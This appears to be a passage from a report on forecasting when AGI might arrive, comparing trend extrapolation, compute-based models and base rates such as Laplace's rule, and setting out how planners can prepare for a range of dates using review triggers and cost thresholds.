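| Using base rates | The coming years will resemble the past cases chosen |

Trend extrapolation uses the most recent data and has done well on benchmarks. If a 50% time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, about the most METR could then measure reliably, doubled every seven months, it would reach a working month in spring 2028 and a working year in mid-2030. If neither level amounts to AGI, the method gives no date for AGI, however steady the trend. The AI Futures Project's extrapolations depend on a similar choice of end point.

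Some models forecast AGI by estimating how much computing power it would take to train and when developers will have that much. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power among the most robust signals available, but stress that computing power is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. The amount required is also very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model, Biological Anchors, starts from the computing capacity of the human brain, which researchers can estimate only to within several orders of magnitude. With training runs growing fourfold a year, AGI would be about five years away if it needs a thousand times the computing power of today's largest run, and about ten years away if it needs a million times.

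A forecaster can set aside the details and use a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened. Under one simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, an event that hasn't happened in n years has an m / (n + m + 1) chance of happening within the next m years. AI research got its name in 1956, so 70 years without AGI give a 12% chance in the next ten. Counting only from 2012, when deep learning took off, gives 40%. Most of the disagreement is about which starting year is right, which the formula can't settle.

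The economists surveyed by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues also relied on historical base rates. They expected growth of only about 3.5% a year even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economies grew at similar rates in the boom after the Second World War, but that may be the wrong comparison if no earlier technology could replace most workers.

Many of the forecasters in the pool already use these methods, so adding the results as extra forecasts would count them twice. The results work better as a check on the pooled forecast. If someone's pooled forecast for the next ten years is 42% and the long base rate is 12%, they should be able to say what has changed since 1956 to justify the difference.

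### Planning for several dates

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to prepare for a range of years instead of looking for the right one. Some preparations are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as employing people who can test AI systems. Others make sense only if it arrives at certain times. For example, waiting to see what happens to jobs before retraining workers works only if change is slow enough to leave time for retraining. Sarma and colleagues recommend labelling each plan of this kind with the date it depends on, and deciding in advance what evidence would lead to a review.

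They suggest two such triggers: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either should make a planner reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is far off. The second needs more precise wording, because AI already writes most of Google DeepMind's production code. That might seem to meet it, but people are still involved in most of the changes.

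Sarma and colleagues also warn against letting triggers set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little after any one of them. People often can't tell what a milestone means until it arrives, so it is better to commit to a review than to a particular action. Some preparations have to start before the evidence arrives. A government can wait until jobs disappear to pay extra unemployment benefits, but it may need years to set up a system that can pay them.

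An objection to weighing all the dates evenly is that preparing too late can cost far more than preparing too early. If preparing costs $1 million and being caught unprepared would cost $10 million, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of AGI in time to matter is above 10%. The pooled forecasts of 35%, 42% and 57% all favor preparing in that case. If being unprepared would cost only $2 million, the threshold rises to 50%. Only the 57% forecast then favors preparing, so the decision depends on the choice of weights.

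Sarma and colleagues think this argument has merit but could justify almost any spending, since a planner can always imagine a worse disaster. Preparing too early does harm that is harder to see, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or research that nobody starts. The harms of preparing too early or too late should affect the decision but not the forecast. A planner who forecasts an earlier date because preparing late would be harmful, and then prepares early for the same reason, counts that harm twice.
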